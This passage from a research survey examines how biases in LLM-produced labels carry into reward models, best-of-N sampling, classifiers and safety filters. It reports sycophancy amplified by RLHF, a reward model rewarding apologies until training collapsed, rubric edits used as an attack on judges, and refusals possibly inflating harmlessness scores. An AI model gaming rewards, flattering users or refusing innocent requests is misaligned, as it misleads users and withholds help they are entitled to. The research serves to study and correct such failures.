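| Order of the answers | Labels favouring A | Learned margin |
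|---|---|---|
| Random, judge without position bias | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| Random | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| A always first | 88.1% | 2.00 |
| A always second | 50.0% | 0.00 |

A fixed order does the most damage. If a dataset always lists one chatbot's answers first, the reward model will attribute the extra preference to whatever distinguishes those answers, such as their length or style, because it scores each answer separately, without the order as an input. Shuffling the pairs, as in Argilla's tutorial, prevents this but still leaves a margin of 0.80.

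Asking the judge about both orders and averaging its probabilities gives the same 69.0%, so it doesn't restore the margin. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derive the general rule. For answers of nearly equal quality, a position bias of $\beta$ multiplies the margin by

$$1 - \tanh^2(\beta/2)$$

which is 0.79 when $\beta$ is 1. A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time keeps only 36% of the margin. Liu and colleagues were studying how strongly judges respond to quality when they rank chatbots, but the calculation is the same. They tested the rule on 15 real judges, using separate prompts to estimate the position bias and to measure the shrinkage, and the correlation between predicted and observed shrinkage was 0.99 on a logarithmic scale.

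Large margins shrink less than small ones. If every margin shrank by the same factor, the ranking of answers would survive and only the training signal would weaken. Suppose three answers have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, with the same position bias of 1. The margins between neighbouring answers shrink from 1 to 0.80 each and add up to 1.60, but comparing the best and worst answers directly gives 1.67. The mismatch is small in this example, but no set of three scores fits all of these margins. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that such mismatches occur generally with order-averaged labels. Both papers avoid the problem by recording the order and estimating position bias separately.

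### A favoured tone becomes part of the reward

Prompt framing can bias a judge toward a feature of an answer instead of its position. Suppose a safety-framed prompt leads the judge to add 0.5 to the margin of any answer with a cautious tone. If a plain answer is better than a cautious one by 0.3, the judge prefers the cautious one by 0.2. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove this error, because the cautious answer gets the bonus in either position. A reward model trained on these labels learns to add the same 0.5 to cautious answers.

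A small shift in the labels can change what a model learns from them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a hypothetical case in which human raters under stress make 20% of the labels, and stress raises their preference for a certain kind of answer by 15 percentage points. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, the share of labels favoring that kind rises from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the margin the model learns between them. A prompt that shifted an LLM judge's verdicts by three percentage points in one direction would have the same effect.

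The developer then trains a language model to earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $\Delta r$ is the extra reward, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of producing the favoured answer instead of the other by

$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$$

An extra reward of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 3.3 when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and by 11 when it is 0.05 (both values of $\lambda$ are arbitrary). Direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, has the same problem. It is derived from the same penalised objective and the same formula for preferences, as Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains.

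### Choosing the best of many answers

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes $N$ answers to a request and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

Here is a made-up case in which half of a model's answers are cautious and tone has nothing to do with quality. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the reward model adds 1 point for caution. Between one cautious and one plain answer, it prefers the cautious one 59.5% of the time. But cautious answers with a quality above 9 score more than 10, which no plain answer can reach. Each new answer has a 5% chance of being one of these, and a single one is enough to guarantee that a cautious answer wins. When there are none, the two kinds win almost equally often, so the chance that the chosen answer is cautious is about

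$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.95)^N$$

| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer is cautious |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 16 | 78% |
| 64 | 98% |

The reward model's bias would barely show up in a check on quality. With 16 answers to choose from, the average quality of the chosen answer is 9.29, compared with 9.41 if the reward model had no bias.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general result. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if not, and let $U$ be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. Then

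$$\text{change in the feature's share} = N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big)$$

As $N$ grows, $U^{N-1}$ becomes negligible for all but the highest-scoring answers. The feature spreads if it is over-represented among those answers, even if its average reward is unremarkable. It cannot spread if the language model never produces it.

The researchers studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each question containing such a belief, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers ran best-of-$N$ sampling, the share of agreeing answers rose with $N$ on those questions and fell on the rest. This is partly a result of the design, since they grouped the questions by reward and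 then selected answers by reward. The test is still fair because the rewards used to group the questions were measured on a different model's answers.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model produced more and more apologies until training collapsed. The paper doesn't trace the reward model's preference to particular labels.

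Even label errors that favour no particular feature can cause trouble when a reward model is used to pick the best of many answers. A reward model trained on limited data learns some of these errors, so the answer it scores highest may be one it has overrated. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in which quality first rises and then falls as $N$, the number of answers sampled, grows. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that in an earlier experiment with 25% label noise, quality fell once $N$ exceeded 16.

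### When models label data for their successors

A student can become the next annotator. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a model that its developers retrain in rounds. Each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the latest model, and the new model trains on everything collected so far. Suppose training never adds more than $\delta$ to the bias already in the data. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total added bias then stays below

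$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

however many rounds follow. If models supply half of the new labels, the limit is $2\delta$, and if they supply 80%, it is $5\delta$. Without any new human labels, there is no limit.

The size of $\delta$ depends on how the model chooses its labels. In their example, two thirds of a set of photographs show nurses and the rest show doctors, with nothing in the pictures to distinguish them. A model that always gives the most probable label, as LLM annotators do at temperature zero, labels every photograph "nurse". A model that samples labels in proportion to their probabilities keeps the share of nurses at two thirds, although it mislabels more individual photographs. Training on the annotator's probabilities, as Anthropic's researchers did for *Constitutional AI*, avoids overcounting the most probable label.

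Taori and Hashimoto's experiments mostly fit the theory. In an image set where half the images showed dogs, the share that the model called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when models supplied 80% of the new labels, and overall accuracy improved because the dataset kept growing. The result was much worse for photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled as women. The first model already predicted women 90% of the time, and this rose to 97% after 16 rounds. Even when humans supplied half of the new labels, it reached 95%. When the small language model GPT-2 searched for the most probable continuation, the average number of quotation marks in its text rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the estimated limit. When it sampled instead, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The experiments used image models and an old language model, and the inputs came from the same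 source in every round, which may not hold for text on the web.

A simple recursion shows when such a bias levels off. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose each generation of models inherits a share $s$ of the previous generation's bias and adds new bias $d$:

$$B_{t+1} = s\,B_t + d$$

If $s$ is below 1, the bias approaches $d/(1-s)$. The table starts from zero and adds 2 percentage points per generation.

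| Share inherited | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | Keeps growing |
| 1.1 | 2.0 | 12.2 | 31.9 | Grows ever faster |

A real percentage cannot exceed 100. Setting $s$ to the model-labelled share of new data, $k/(m+k)$, and $d$ to $\delta$ gives the same limit as Taori and Hashimoto's. If $s$ is above 1, each generation exaggerates the bias it receives, which can happen when developers train the next model on answers chosen by best-of-N sampling.

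The recursion also assumes that every generation adds bias in the same direction. If one annotator is too strict and the next too lenient, part of the bias cancels. Cancellation is less likely when successive annotators are closely related, like GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which both labelled GLiGuard's training data.

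## Classifiers and safety filters trained on LLM labels

*Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024) estimates that labelling 6.2 million tweets with GPT-4 would have cost nearly $9,000, while labelling 1,000 of them and training a small classifier to label the rest would have cost under $15. Several teams have tested how well such classifiers perform. They mostly compare LLM labels with human labels without varying the labelling prompt, so their results show how an LLM's labelling errors affect the classifier trained on them, but not which errors came from the prompt's wording.

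### GPT-4 labels for 14 tasks

Pangakis and Wolken took 14 yes/no tasks from five published studies, such as deciding whether a speech in the US Congress is about immigration. The human labels were in password-protected archives, so they were probably not in GPT-4's training data. For each task, the researchers trained three small language models, once on 1,000 texts labelled by GPT-4 and once on 1,000 labelled by people. They then tested every trained model on 1,000 other texts that people had labelled.

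The table shows the median results. Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category's texts that the model flags.

| Model | Training labels | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 itself | None | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| BERT | Human | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| BERT | GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| DistilBERT | Human | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
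| DistilBERT | GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa | Human | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa | GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Pangakis and Wolken conclude that GPT-4 labels and human labels produce comparable classifiers. This is fair for BERT, which lost about 0.04 in F1 when trained on GPT-4 labels, but less so for DistilBERT, which lost 0.10, and RoBERTa, which lost 0.13. GPT-4's labels were still much better than a small number of human labels, since BERT reached only 0.34 with 250 of them. The comparison slightly favours the human labels because the same annotators labelled the test set, so a classifier trained on their labels could score higher by learning their habits.

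The kinds of error differ more than the F1 scores do. GPT-4 flagged too many texts, and so did the models trained on its labels. About half of the texts that BERT flagged after training on GPT-4's labels were false alarms. When trained on human labels, BERT raised far fewer false alarms but missed more of the texts it should have flagged.

The effect was large in one task, where GPT-4 had to find references to political groups in headlines and social media posts. The reported scores imply that about 6% of the test texts contained one. GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 11% of the texts that didn't. The three students trained on its labels wrongly flagged 17% to 18% of them, while the students trained on human labels flagged just over 1%. A researcher using GPT-4's students would have estimated that more than 20% of the test texts contained such a reference.

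A student can therefore exaggerate its teacher's error, which is possible in theory when the errors follow a recognisable feature. But each student had only 1,000 examples of a rare category, and a small model may simply not have learned the distinction well.

On the larger of two tasks about fear speech and hate speech, the students erred in the other direction. GPT-4 found 45% of the posts in the category, but its students found only 16% to 25%, compared with 38% to 52% for students trained on human labels. Fewer than a third of the posts that GPT-4 flagged in the test set belonged to the category. If its training labels were as poor, the students had few reliable examples to learn from. An annotator that flags too many posts therefore doesn't necessarily produce a student that does the same.

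Pangakis and Wolken warn that training a classifier on GPT-4's labels would magnify GPT-4's biases rather than offset them. They did not test this separately, but the results on the political task are consistent with it. They did test whether removing unstable labels helps. GPT-4 labelled each text three times with some randomness, and about 85% of the texts got the same label every time. Dropping the others did not improve BERT's average F1, which fell by 0.004, and the remaining labels could still be consistently wrong.

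### Small annotators and rare categories

Lu and Smith tested much weaker annotators, two Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained RoBERTa on up to 5,000 labels from each, five times per dataset, and compared the results with RoBERTa trained on the datasets' original labels. The last column of the table shows the percentage of test texts that all five trained RoBERTa models labeled the same way.

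| Dataset | Training labels | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Same verdict in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Original | 93.8 | 93.8 | 90.0 |
| Film reviews | Qwen 3B | 93.3 | 93.3 | 89.7 |
| Film reviews | Qwen 7B | 93.0 | 92.9 | 86.6 |
| Product types | Original | 96.3 | 96.2 | 95.2 |
| Product types | Qwen 3B | 66.1 | 66.6 | 70.1 |
| Product types | Qwen 7B | 92.7 | 92.9 | 69.4 |
| Party manifestos | Original | 83.6 | 79.4 | 82.0 |
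| Party manifestos | Qwen 3B | 66.0 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| Party manifestos | Qwen 7B | 71.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 |
| Hateful and offensive tweets | Original | 91.1 | 75.2 | 88.5 |
| Hateful and offensive tweets | Qwen 3B | 86.9 | 65.2 | 47.4 |
| Hateful and offensive tweets | Qwen 7B | 83.9 | 56.5 | 77.5 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. On the tweets, replacing the original labels with the 3B model's labels lowered accuracy by 4 points but macro-F1 by 10. Lu and Smith read the errors and found that the annotators and their students did badly on the rarer categories. For a safety filter, errors on rare categories are the worst kind, because harmful texts are usually rare.

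The larger annotator didn't always produce the better student. Students trained on the 7B model's labels were much better at sorting products but worse at classifying tweets, where macro-F1 also varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 5 points).

On party manifestos, students trained on the 7B model's labels all agreed on fewer than a third of the texts. The students differed only in the randomness of training, so whether a text was flagged often depended on chance. This instability matters to anyone subject to the classifier's decisions, and a developer who trains one student and checks its accuracy wouldn't notice it.

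These student models also soon stopped improving as Lu and Smith added more LLM labels. A developer who sees this plateau might conclude that the models can't do any better on the task, when better labels would still help.

Lu and Smith tried two remedies on the 7B model's labels, both of which replace doubtful labels with human ones. Entropy filtering replaces the 5% or 25% of labels where the annotator's probabilities were most evenly spread. The consistency ensemble prompts the annotator several times with different worked examples and replaces every label that changes. The table shows macro-F1 on the three datasets with a clear loss to recover.

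| Dataset | Qwen 7B labels | Entropy filtering | Consistency ensemble | Original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product types | 92.9 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 96.2 |
| Party manifestos | 60.6 | 62.5 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| Hateful and offensive tweets | 56.5 | 61.4 | 74.1 | 75.2 |

Entropy filtering recovered little, and it made the students less consistent with each other on the tweets. The ensemble recovered more than 90% of the lost macro-F1 on manifestos and tweets. It also restored agreement between runs on manifestos, but not on tweets.

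That result may be due as much to adding human labels as to removing labels that change with the prompt, so it may be weaker evidence than it looks that those unstable labels cause much of the harm. On a hard task, a 7B model's answer could change with the examples in the prompt on a large share of texts, and each of those texts then gets a human label. Replacing the same number of labels at random would show how much the selection contributes. Pangakis and Wolken instead found unstable labels by repeating one prompt, then dropped them without replacing them.

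The losses with Qwen are probably larger than a developer would see with a strong annotator in 2026. Lu and Smith say the problem may shrink as models improve. Models trained on GPT-4's labels lost less in most of Pangakis and Wolken's tasks, but neither study has labels from both annotators for the same texts.

### A media-bias classifier and its behaviour

Test scores can hide differences in what two classifiers respond to. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, looked for such differences in classifiers that detect biased word choice in news sentences. Three LLMs with 7 to 13 billion parameters labelled 64,712 sentences, and a majority vote decided each label. After balancing the set by political leaning and label, the researchers trained one RoBERTa classifier on about 34,000 sentences and compared it with another trained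 on about 3,000 sentences labelled by experts.

Both classifiers were scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for guessing. On held-out sentences from the expert-labelled set, the classifier trained on LLM labels scored 0.66 and the one trained on expert labels 0.68. The LLMs' own majority vote scored 0.64, slightly below the classifier trained on LLM labels, probably because some of the LLMs' errors were random enough to average out. On a second dataset that neither classifier had trained on, the one trained on LLM labels did better (0.21 against 0.17), but both scores are poor.

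The extra data accounts for part of this. When Horych and colleagues cut the LLM-labelled set to 3,000 sentences, the classifier's score on the expert-labelled test fell to 0.64, and the classifier wrongly flagged more sentences.

They then made small changes to sentences and checked whether each classifier reacted as it should. The table shows the percentage of cases in which it did.

| Test | Expert labels | LLM labels |
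|---|---|---|
| Calls short factual sentences unbiased | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| Keeps its verdict when a place name changes | 98.4 | 97.1 |
| Keeps its verdict when a pronoun replaces a name | 97.1 | 95.7 |
| Keeps its verdict when one minority replaces another | 89.5 | 85.2 |
| Flags a neutral sentence after loaded words are added | 41.3 | 66.4 |

The classifier trained on LLM labels is more sensitive to loaded words such as "shockingly", as a detector of biased wording should be. Swapping the group named in a sentence also changes its output more often, in about 15% of cases compared with 10%. A moderation filter with this weakness would treat otherwise identical posts differently depending on which group they mention.

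The experiment doesn't establish that the LLM labels caused this, because the two classifiers were trained on different sentences as well as different labels. Horych and colleagues also trained each classifier only once, and Lu and Smith's results show how much a second run can differ. Experts and LLMs would have to label the same sentences to settle the question.

Horych and colleagues' experiments don't measure whether LLM annotators differ in their political leanings, although Kath and colleagues, in their survey of abuse detection, credit the study with revealing that they do. Horych and colleagues cite earlier work on bias in language models as a reason for caution, and they balanced their sentences across the political spectrum to guard against such bias.

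### Errors in labels for abuse

The survey by Kath and colleagues also covers research more directly about harmful content. In Jaremko's (2025) work on implicit abuse, LLMs flagged harmless statements that mentioned sensitive groups and missed insults phrased as euphemisms. The same model could rate a sentence harmful under one prompt template and neutral under another. Di Bonaventura (2025) found that LLMs overreact to sensitive terms. A student model can easily recognise a group's name or a sensitive word, so it would be expected to learn these kinds of error. Both findings are about the annotators, though, and don't show how a classifier trained on their labels behaves.

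In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments for topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. They instructed the models to label unclear cases "other" for topic, "neutral" for sentiment and "no" for hatefulness and sarcasm.

Human annotators labelled 500 of the comments and marked 46 as hateful. Claude marked 26 as hateful, and the other three models each marked between 9 and 11. On average, the LLMs missed 80% of the comments that the annotators had marked as hateful and 75% of those marked as sarcastic.

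Pramanik and colleagues attribute this effect, which they call instruction-induced label collapse, to the rule for unclear cases. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't run the LLM annotators without the rule. The human annotators had the same written guidelines and still found far more hate, although the LLMs' prompt also said to prioritise neutral labels where appropriate. If the rule alone produced the collapse, Claude should have moved towards "neutral" like the other LLMs. Instead, it chose "neutral" for 173 comments, compared with 316 for the human annotators, and "negative" for 231, compared with 90.

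The researchers then trained more than 40 models on the LLM labels. When they tested some of the best ones on the 500 comments with human labels, macro-F1 for hatefulness was 0.48 or 0.49. A classifier that called every comment harmless would score 0.48. So these students had learned to find almost no hate at all, although their accuracy looked good, at around 90%. (Two of the reported accuracies, at 93%, are too high to fit with both 46 hateful comments and so low a macro-F1, so the exact numbers need some caution.)

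The annotators' leniency can't fully explain this result, because the students also missed nearly all the comments that Claude had labeled hateful. Only about 5% of the training comments had a hateful label, and training made one pass through the data. Under those conditions, a student can learn to ignore a rare category even if its labels are correct. The study didn't train the same models on human labels, so it can't separate the effect of the annotators' errors from the difficulty of learning a rare category.

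The direction of error varies. GPT-4 and the models trained on its labels flagged too much on the political task, while the annotators of Bengali comments flagged too little. Kotte likewise found opposite errors in different models. For the safety classifiers that screen chatbots, the published evidence mostly covers only their training labels. For example, the human check of WildGuard's labels doesn't show how many of the rejected labels the finished classifier repeats.

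### The missing experiment on prompts

None of these studies changes only the labelling prompt and then compares the classifiers trained on the resulting labels, and we know of no other published experiment that does, though several do part of this.

Pangakis and Wolken revised their prompts after reading GPT-4's mistakes. At first it marked any speech that mentioned a foreign country as being about immigration, so they added a sentence to rule this out. The revisions usually raised F1 a little but lowered recall in more tasks than they raised it. Pangakis and Wolken trained student models only on labels from the revised prompts. Training a second set on the original labels would have shown whether BERT also learned to label speech that mentioned a foreign country as being about immigration.

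Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, varied the definition much more systematically. They wrote 24 definitions of media bias, six for each of four types, and had four LLMs rate the same 300 articles under every definition on a six-point scale. The definitions of linguistic bias concerned word choice, grammar that hides who did something, or demeaning labels. The largest gap between the average ratings for any two of these definitions was 0.84 points among people and 1.08 to 1.47 among the LLMs. Lengthening a definition while keeping its meaning had little effect, so the gaps come from asking different questions, and most of these gaps are legitimate. For three of the four types, ratings changed most for articles in the middle of the scale, which determine where a classifier's boundary falls. Wessel and colleagues say that classifiers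 might inherit the differences, but they didn't train any.

*Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) uses different prompts to label text and trains a student model on the labels. One prompt lets the annotator list several possible labels when it is unsure. When Llama 3.1 8B sorted questions by type this way, its lists contained the right label for 90% of the questions and averaged two labels each. This prompt changes both what the annotator is asked to produce and what the student learns from, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of wording.

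The closest study to the missing experiment used human annotators. Kern and colleagues trained a separate BERT classifier on the labels collected with each of five screen layouts. The classifiers differed considerably in performance, predictions and how quickly they improved with more data.

An LLM version would need one annotator, one set of texts and several prompts with the same codebook, with one prompt run twice as a baseline. To test a safety frame, for instance, a researcher could write five neutral prompts and five safety-framed ones. The researcher would then train a separate copy of the same student model on each set of labels, and another on human labels for the same texts. Several people should label each test text independently.

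The result to look for is how much of the difference between annotators survives in their students. For false alarms under prompts A and B, this is

$$\text{share passed on} = \frac{\text{student B's rate} - \text{student A's rate}}{\text{annotator B's rate} - \text{annotator A's rate}}$$

A value of 1 means that the students inherit the whole difference, and a value of 0 means that training removes it. In the forum example, the annotator's false alarm rates under the two prompts differ by 8 points. With random errors and an ideal student, the value would be 0. If prompt B's false alarms all fell on the 1,000 posts that quote slurs, its student would flag 11.1% of the harmless posts, and the value would be 11.1/8, or about 1.4. The researcher should also calculate the value separately for posts that quote insults, mention particular groups or use a dialect, because an average over all posts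 can hide a large change in one of these types of post.

Each set of labels also needs enough training runs. If a student's accuracy has a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{2/n}$$

On Lu and Smith's tweets, $s$ was 5.3 points with labels from the 7B model. Five runs per prompt would give a standard error of 3.4 points, so a real difference of 6 points could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 56 runs per prompt. With labels from the 3B model, $s$ was 1.7 points, and five runs per prompt would almost achieve that 1-point standard error.

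Labelling 1,000 texts with ten prompts would cost less than $150 at the prices Pangakis and Wolken paid, and the student models are small, so cost is not much of an obstacle. Baumann and colleagues' collection may already include some of the labels. It works out at roughly 3,000 texts per task for each model and prompt, which is enough to train and test students like BERT, although some of the prompts differ in detail and examples as well as wording.

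## Reward models and language models trained on AI preference labels

Researchers have come closer to the missing experiment with preference labels than with classifiers. The process has more steps than it does for classifiers, because a reward model usually stands between the labels and the finished language model. Training uses only the labels, so a biased set of labels has the same effect whether the bias came from the prompt's framing, the judge's fixed preferences or human annotators. Studies of any of these biases can show what happens in the later steps, but only a study that changes the labelling instructions can show that a framing effect carries through to the trained model.

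### Two labelling prompts and two trained models

Lee and colleagues used several prompts to have PaLM 2 label pairs of summaries and chatbot answers, and checked how often its choices matched people's. For summaries, the short prompt is just a question about which one is better. The detailed prompt first defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as instructions for human raters do. They also tried adding worked examples, or telling the model to explain its reasoning before it chose. The table shows the percentage of labels that matched human preferences.

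| Labelling prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Short, two examples | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Short, with reasoning | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Detailed | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Detailed, with reasoning, two examples | 76.8 | 67.4 | 69.2 |

No prompt was best at all three tasks. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed prompt lowered its agreement on summaries to 69.8%. Each task had only 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, so differences of a percentage point or less may be due to chance.

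Lee and colleagues then trained two summarising models that differed only in the prompt used to generate their preference labels. The figures in the next table are percentages, and the starting model is the model before any preference training.

| | Short prompt | Detailed prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that match human preferences | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Reward model's accuracy on human preferences | 77.9 | 74.2 |
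| Trained model preferred to the starting model | 63 | 67 |
| Trained model preferred to the other trained model | 41 | 59 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 45 | 55 |

The 59% differs significantly from an even split, but Lee and colleagues report no test for the 55% that remains after adjusting for length.

The labelling prompt therefore seems to have affected the finished model, but this is weak evidence about framing. The detailed prompt adds definitions and a reasoning step, so it changes both the information the judge has and how it reaches a verdict, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. There is also only one trained model per prompt, and the significance test allows for variation between summaries and raters but not between training runs. In the main experiment, a model trained with the same detailed prompt beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 67%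 here, a gap as large as the one between the two prompts. Lee and colleagues say that two models are too few for a firm conclusion.

The extra 1.9 points of agreement also may not explain the whole difference. Two sets of labels that match people's choices 76.1% and 78.0% of the time must differ on at least 1.9% of the pairs, but could differ on as many as 45.9%. The reward models trained on the probabilities behind the labels, which may also have changed, as they did when Anthropic's annotator reasoned before choosing.

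The reward model trained on the short prompt's labels predicted human preferences better, by 3.7 points, but the finished model trained with it wrote summaries that people liked less. A developer who chose a labelling prompt by reward model accuracy would have picked the wrong one here.

### AI labels compared with human labels

In the main experiment, the AI labels often differed from human labels, but this did little visible harm to the model trained on them. Raters preferred that model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels. For helpfulness, the figures were 63% and 64%. In direct comparisons, the two kinds of model were about even.

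Models with equal win rates can make different errors. Lee and colleagues read the summaries and noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age, while the one trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences. A blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but a sample that small would reveal only a large difference.

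The AI labels had a clear advantage on harmlessness. Raters judged 88% of the answers harmless after the model was trained on AI labels, 76% after it was trained on human labels and 64% before either kind of training. The advantage may reflect stricter labelling more than better judgement, because a refusal counts as harmless even when the request was innocent. The labelling prompt may also have contributed, since it asked PaLM 2 to choose the more *harmful* of two answers. Lee and colleagues varied the prompt's detail, examples and reasoning, but did not try asking which answer was less harmful.

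### Changing the principles

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, changed the instructions much more. They replaced Anthropic's list of principles with roughly one sentence, "do what's best for humanity", and trained chatbots on the resulting AI feedback. The largest models became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power or similar motives, although the sentence doesn't mention such motives. Longer lists still gave better control over specific kinds of harm.

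The written principles therefore reach the trained model, at least in the details. But most of the standard must come from what the judge already knows, because otherwise one sentence would not be enough. Alloula and colleagues likewise found that safety judges' accuracy hardly changed when the prompt omitted the policy. If the judge supplies most of the standard, small changes of wording may matter less than the length of a constitution suggests. Comparing one sentence with a long list doesn't test this, because the two differ in content as well as presentation.

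A later project, *C3AI* (2025), classifies 185 principles by whether their wording is positive or negative and whether they describe a trait or a behaviour. It also trains a model on 15 principles selected from 58 of Anthropic's, which tests which principles to include. To test framing, a researcher would have to write the same principles twice, once as things to prefer and once as things to avoid, and train a model on each version.

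The most direct evidence comes from *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*. In it, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) report that natural-looking edits to a judge's rubric shifted its preference labels in one direction, and that models trained on those labels shifted as well. They searched for edits that had this effect, so ordinary revisions may have a smaller one.

### Bias added to the labels on purpose

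Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, put a known bias directly into the labels instead of changing the prompt. The task was to recommend one of two occupations to a person described in a short text. Women hold at least 90% of the jobs in one occupation and at most 10% in the other. Only the person's name and pronouns varied.

Three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) first chose between the two recommendations. The researchers then flipped, with probability $q$, each choice that went against the gender stereotype. At $q = 0$, between 52% and 58% of the choices fitted the stereotype, depending on the model, and at $q = 1$ all of them did. The researchers fine-tuned five existing reward models on these labels, used each one to select the best answers for 1,000 new cases, and trained language models on those answers.

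The bias in the labels reached the trained models, which recommended stereotyped jobs more often as $q$ rose. They also recommended more films that MovieLens ratings associate with the person's gender, although none of the biased labels concerned films. Theory predicts this when label errors depend on a recognisable feature, here the combination of a name and a job.

Even the smallest dose, $q = 0.2$, has a large effect on the labels compared with most framing effects. It raises the share of stereotyped labels by 8 to 10 points, about as much as a sentence about consequences shifted the verdicts of the most affected judge in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. A frame that produced the same labels would have the same effect on the trained model, but nobody has shown that a frame produces labels like these.

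Gaebler and colleagues also tested a remedy. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 separately scored behaviours, and kept the 89 that mattered most for their tasks. The reward for an answer $y$ to a request $x$ is a weighted sum of its scores on these items:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{89} \beta_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score on item $i$, and the weights $\beta_i$ come from the preference labels. With this reward, the trained models' share of stereotyped recommendations hardly changed as $q$ rose. One item measures whether the answer treats people differently because of their gender, but no item records which gender benefits. The reward model therefore cannot directly learn to prefer the stereotype, whatever the labels contain.

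The setup of the comparison somewhat favours the rubric. The ordinary reward models were trained on 400 hiring labels, any of which could be flipped. The rubric's weights came from 200 of those labels and unchanged rankings from three other tasks, which may have diluted the bias. The rubric also requires more labelling. The model being trained graded its own candidate answers on every item, producing about 2.35 million grades for Gemma. Most items have their own definition, scale and worked examples, so each is a small labelling prompt whose wording could shift the grades.

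### Labels that reward agreement with the user

In the same study, Gaebler and colleagues looked for a bias they had not added. They asked the three models for feedback on poems and mathematical solutions that the user had said they liked or disliked. The models were given Claude's whole constitution, which discourages sycophancy, and then ranked sets of candidate answers that each gave the text a different rating from 1 to 5.

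Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy, giving it a positive weight, while the weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. To measure sycophancy, the grader obtained a fresh answer to the same request with the user's opinion removed, then checked whether the original answer had moved towards what the user wanted to hear. This comparison helps separate sycophancy from deserved praise, such as praise for a good poem.

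The user's opinion is part of the conversation being judged, and the labelling prompt never changed. The result therefore shows that one judge's fixed preference overrode its written instructions, not that the developer's framing of the labelling task had an effect.

The researchers then added a penalty for sycophancy to the reward. After training, the gap between the ratings for "liked" and "disliked" texts shrank in all three models, including on written arguments, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. Two of the models, Qwen and GPT-OSS, had labels that did not reward sycophancy, so a model can evidently be sycophantic without learning it from these labels. Some gap remained even with a strong penalty, partly because the sycophancy scores contain errors.

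In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in five public reward models. They took questions where a reward model scored the right answer highest and added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table shows how often the model then preferred the suggested answer.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
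| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

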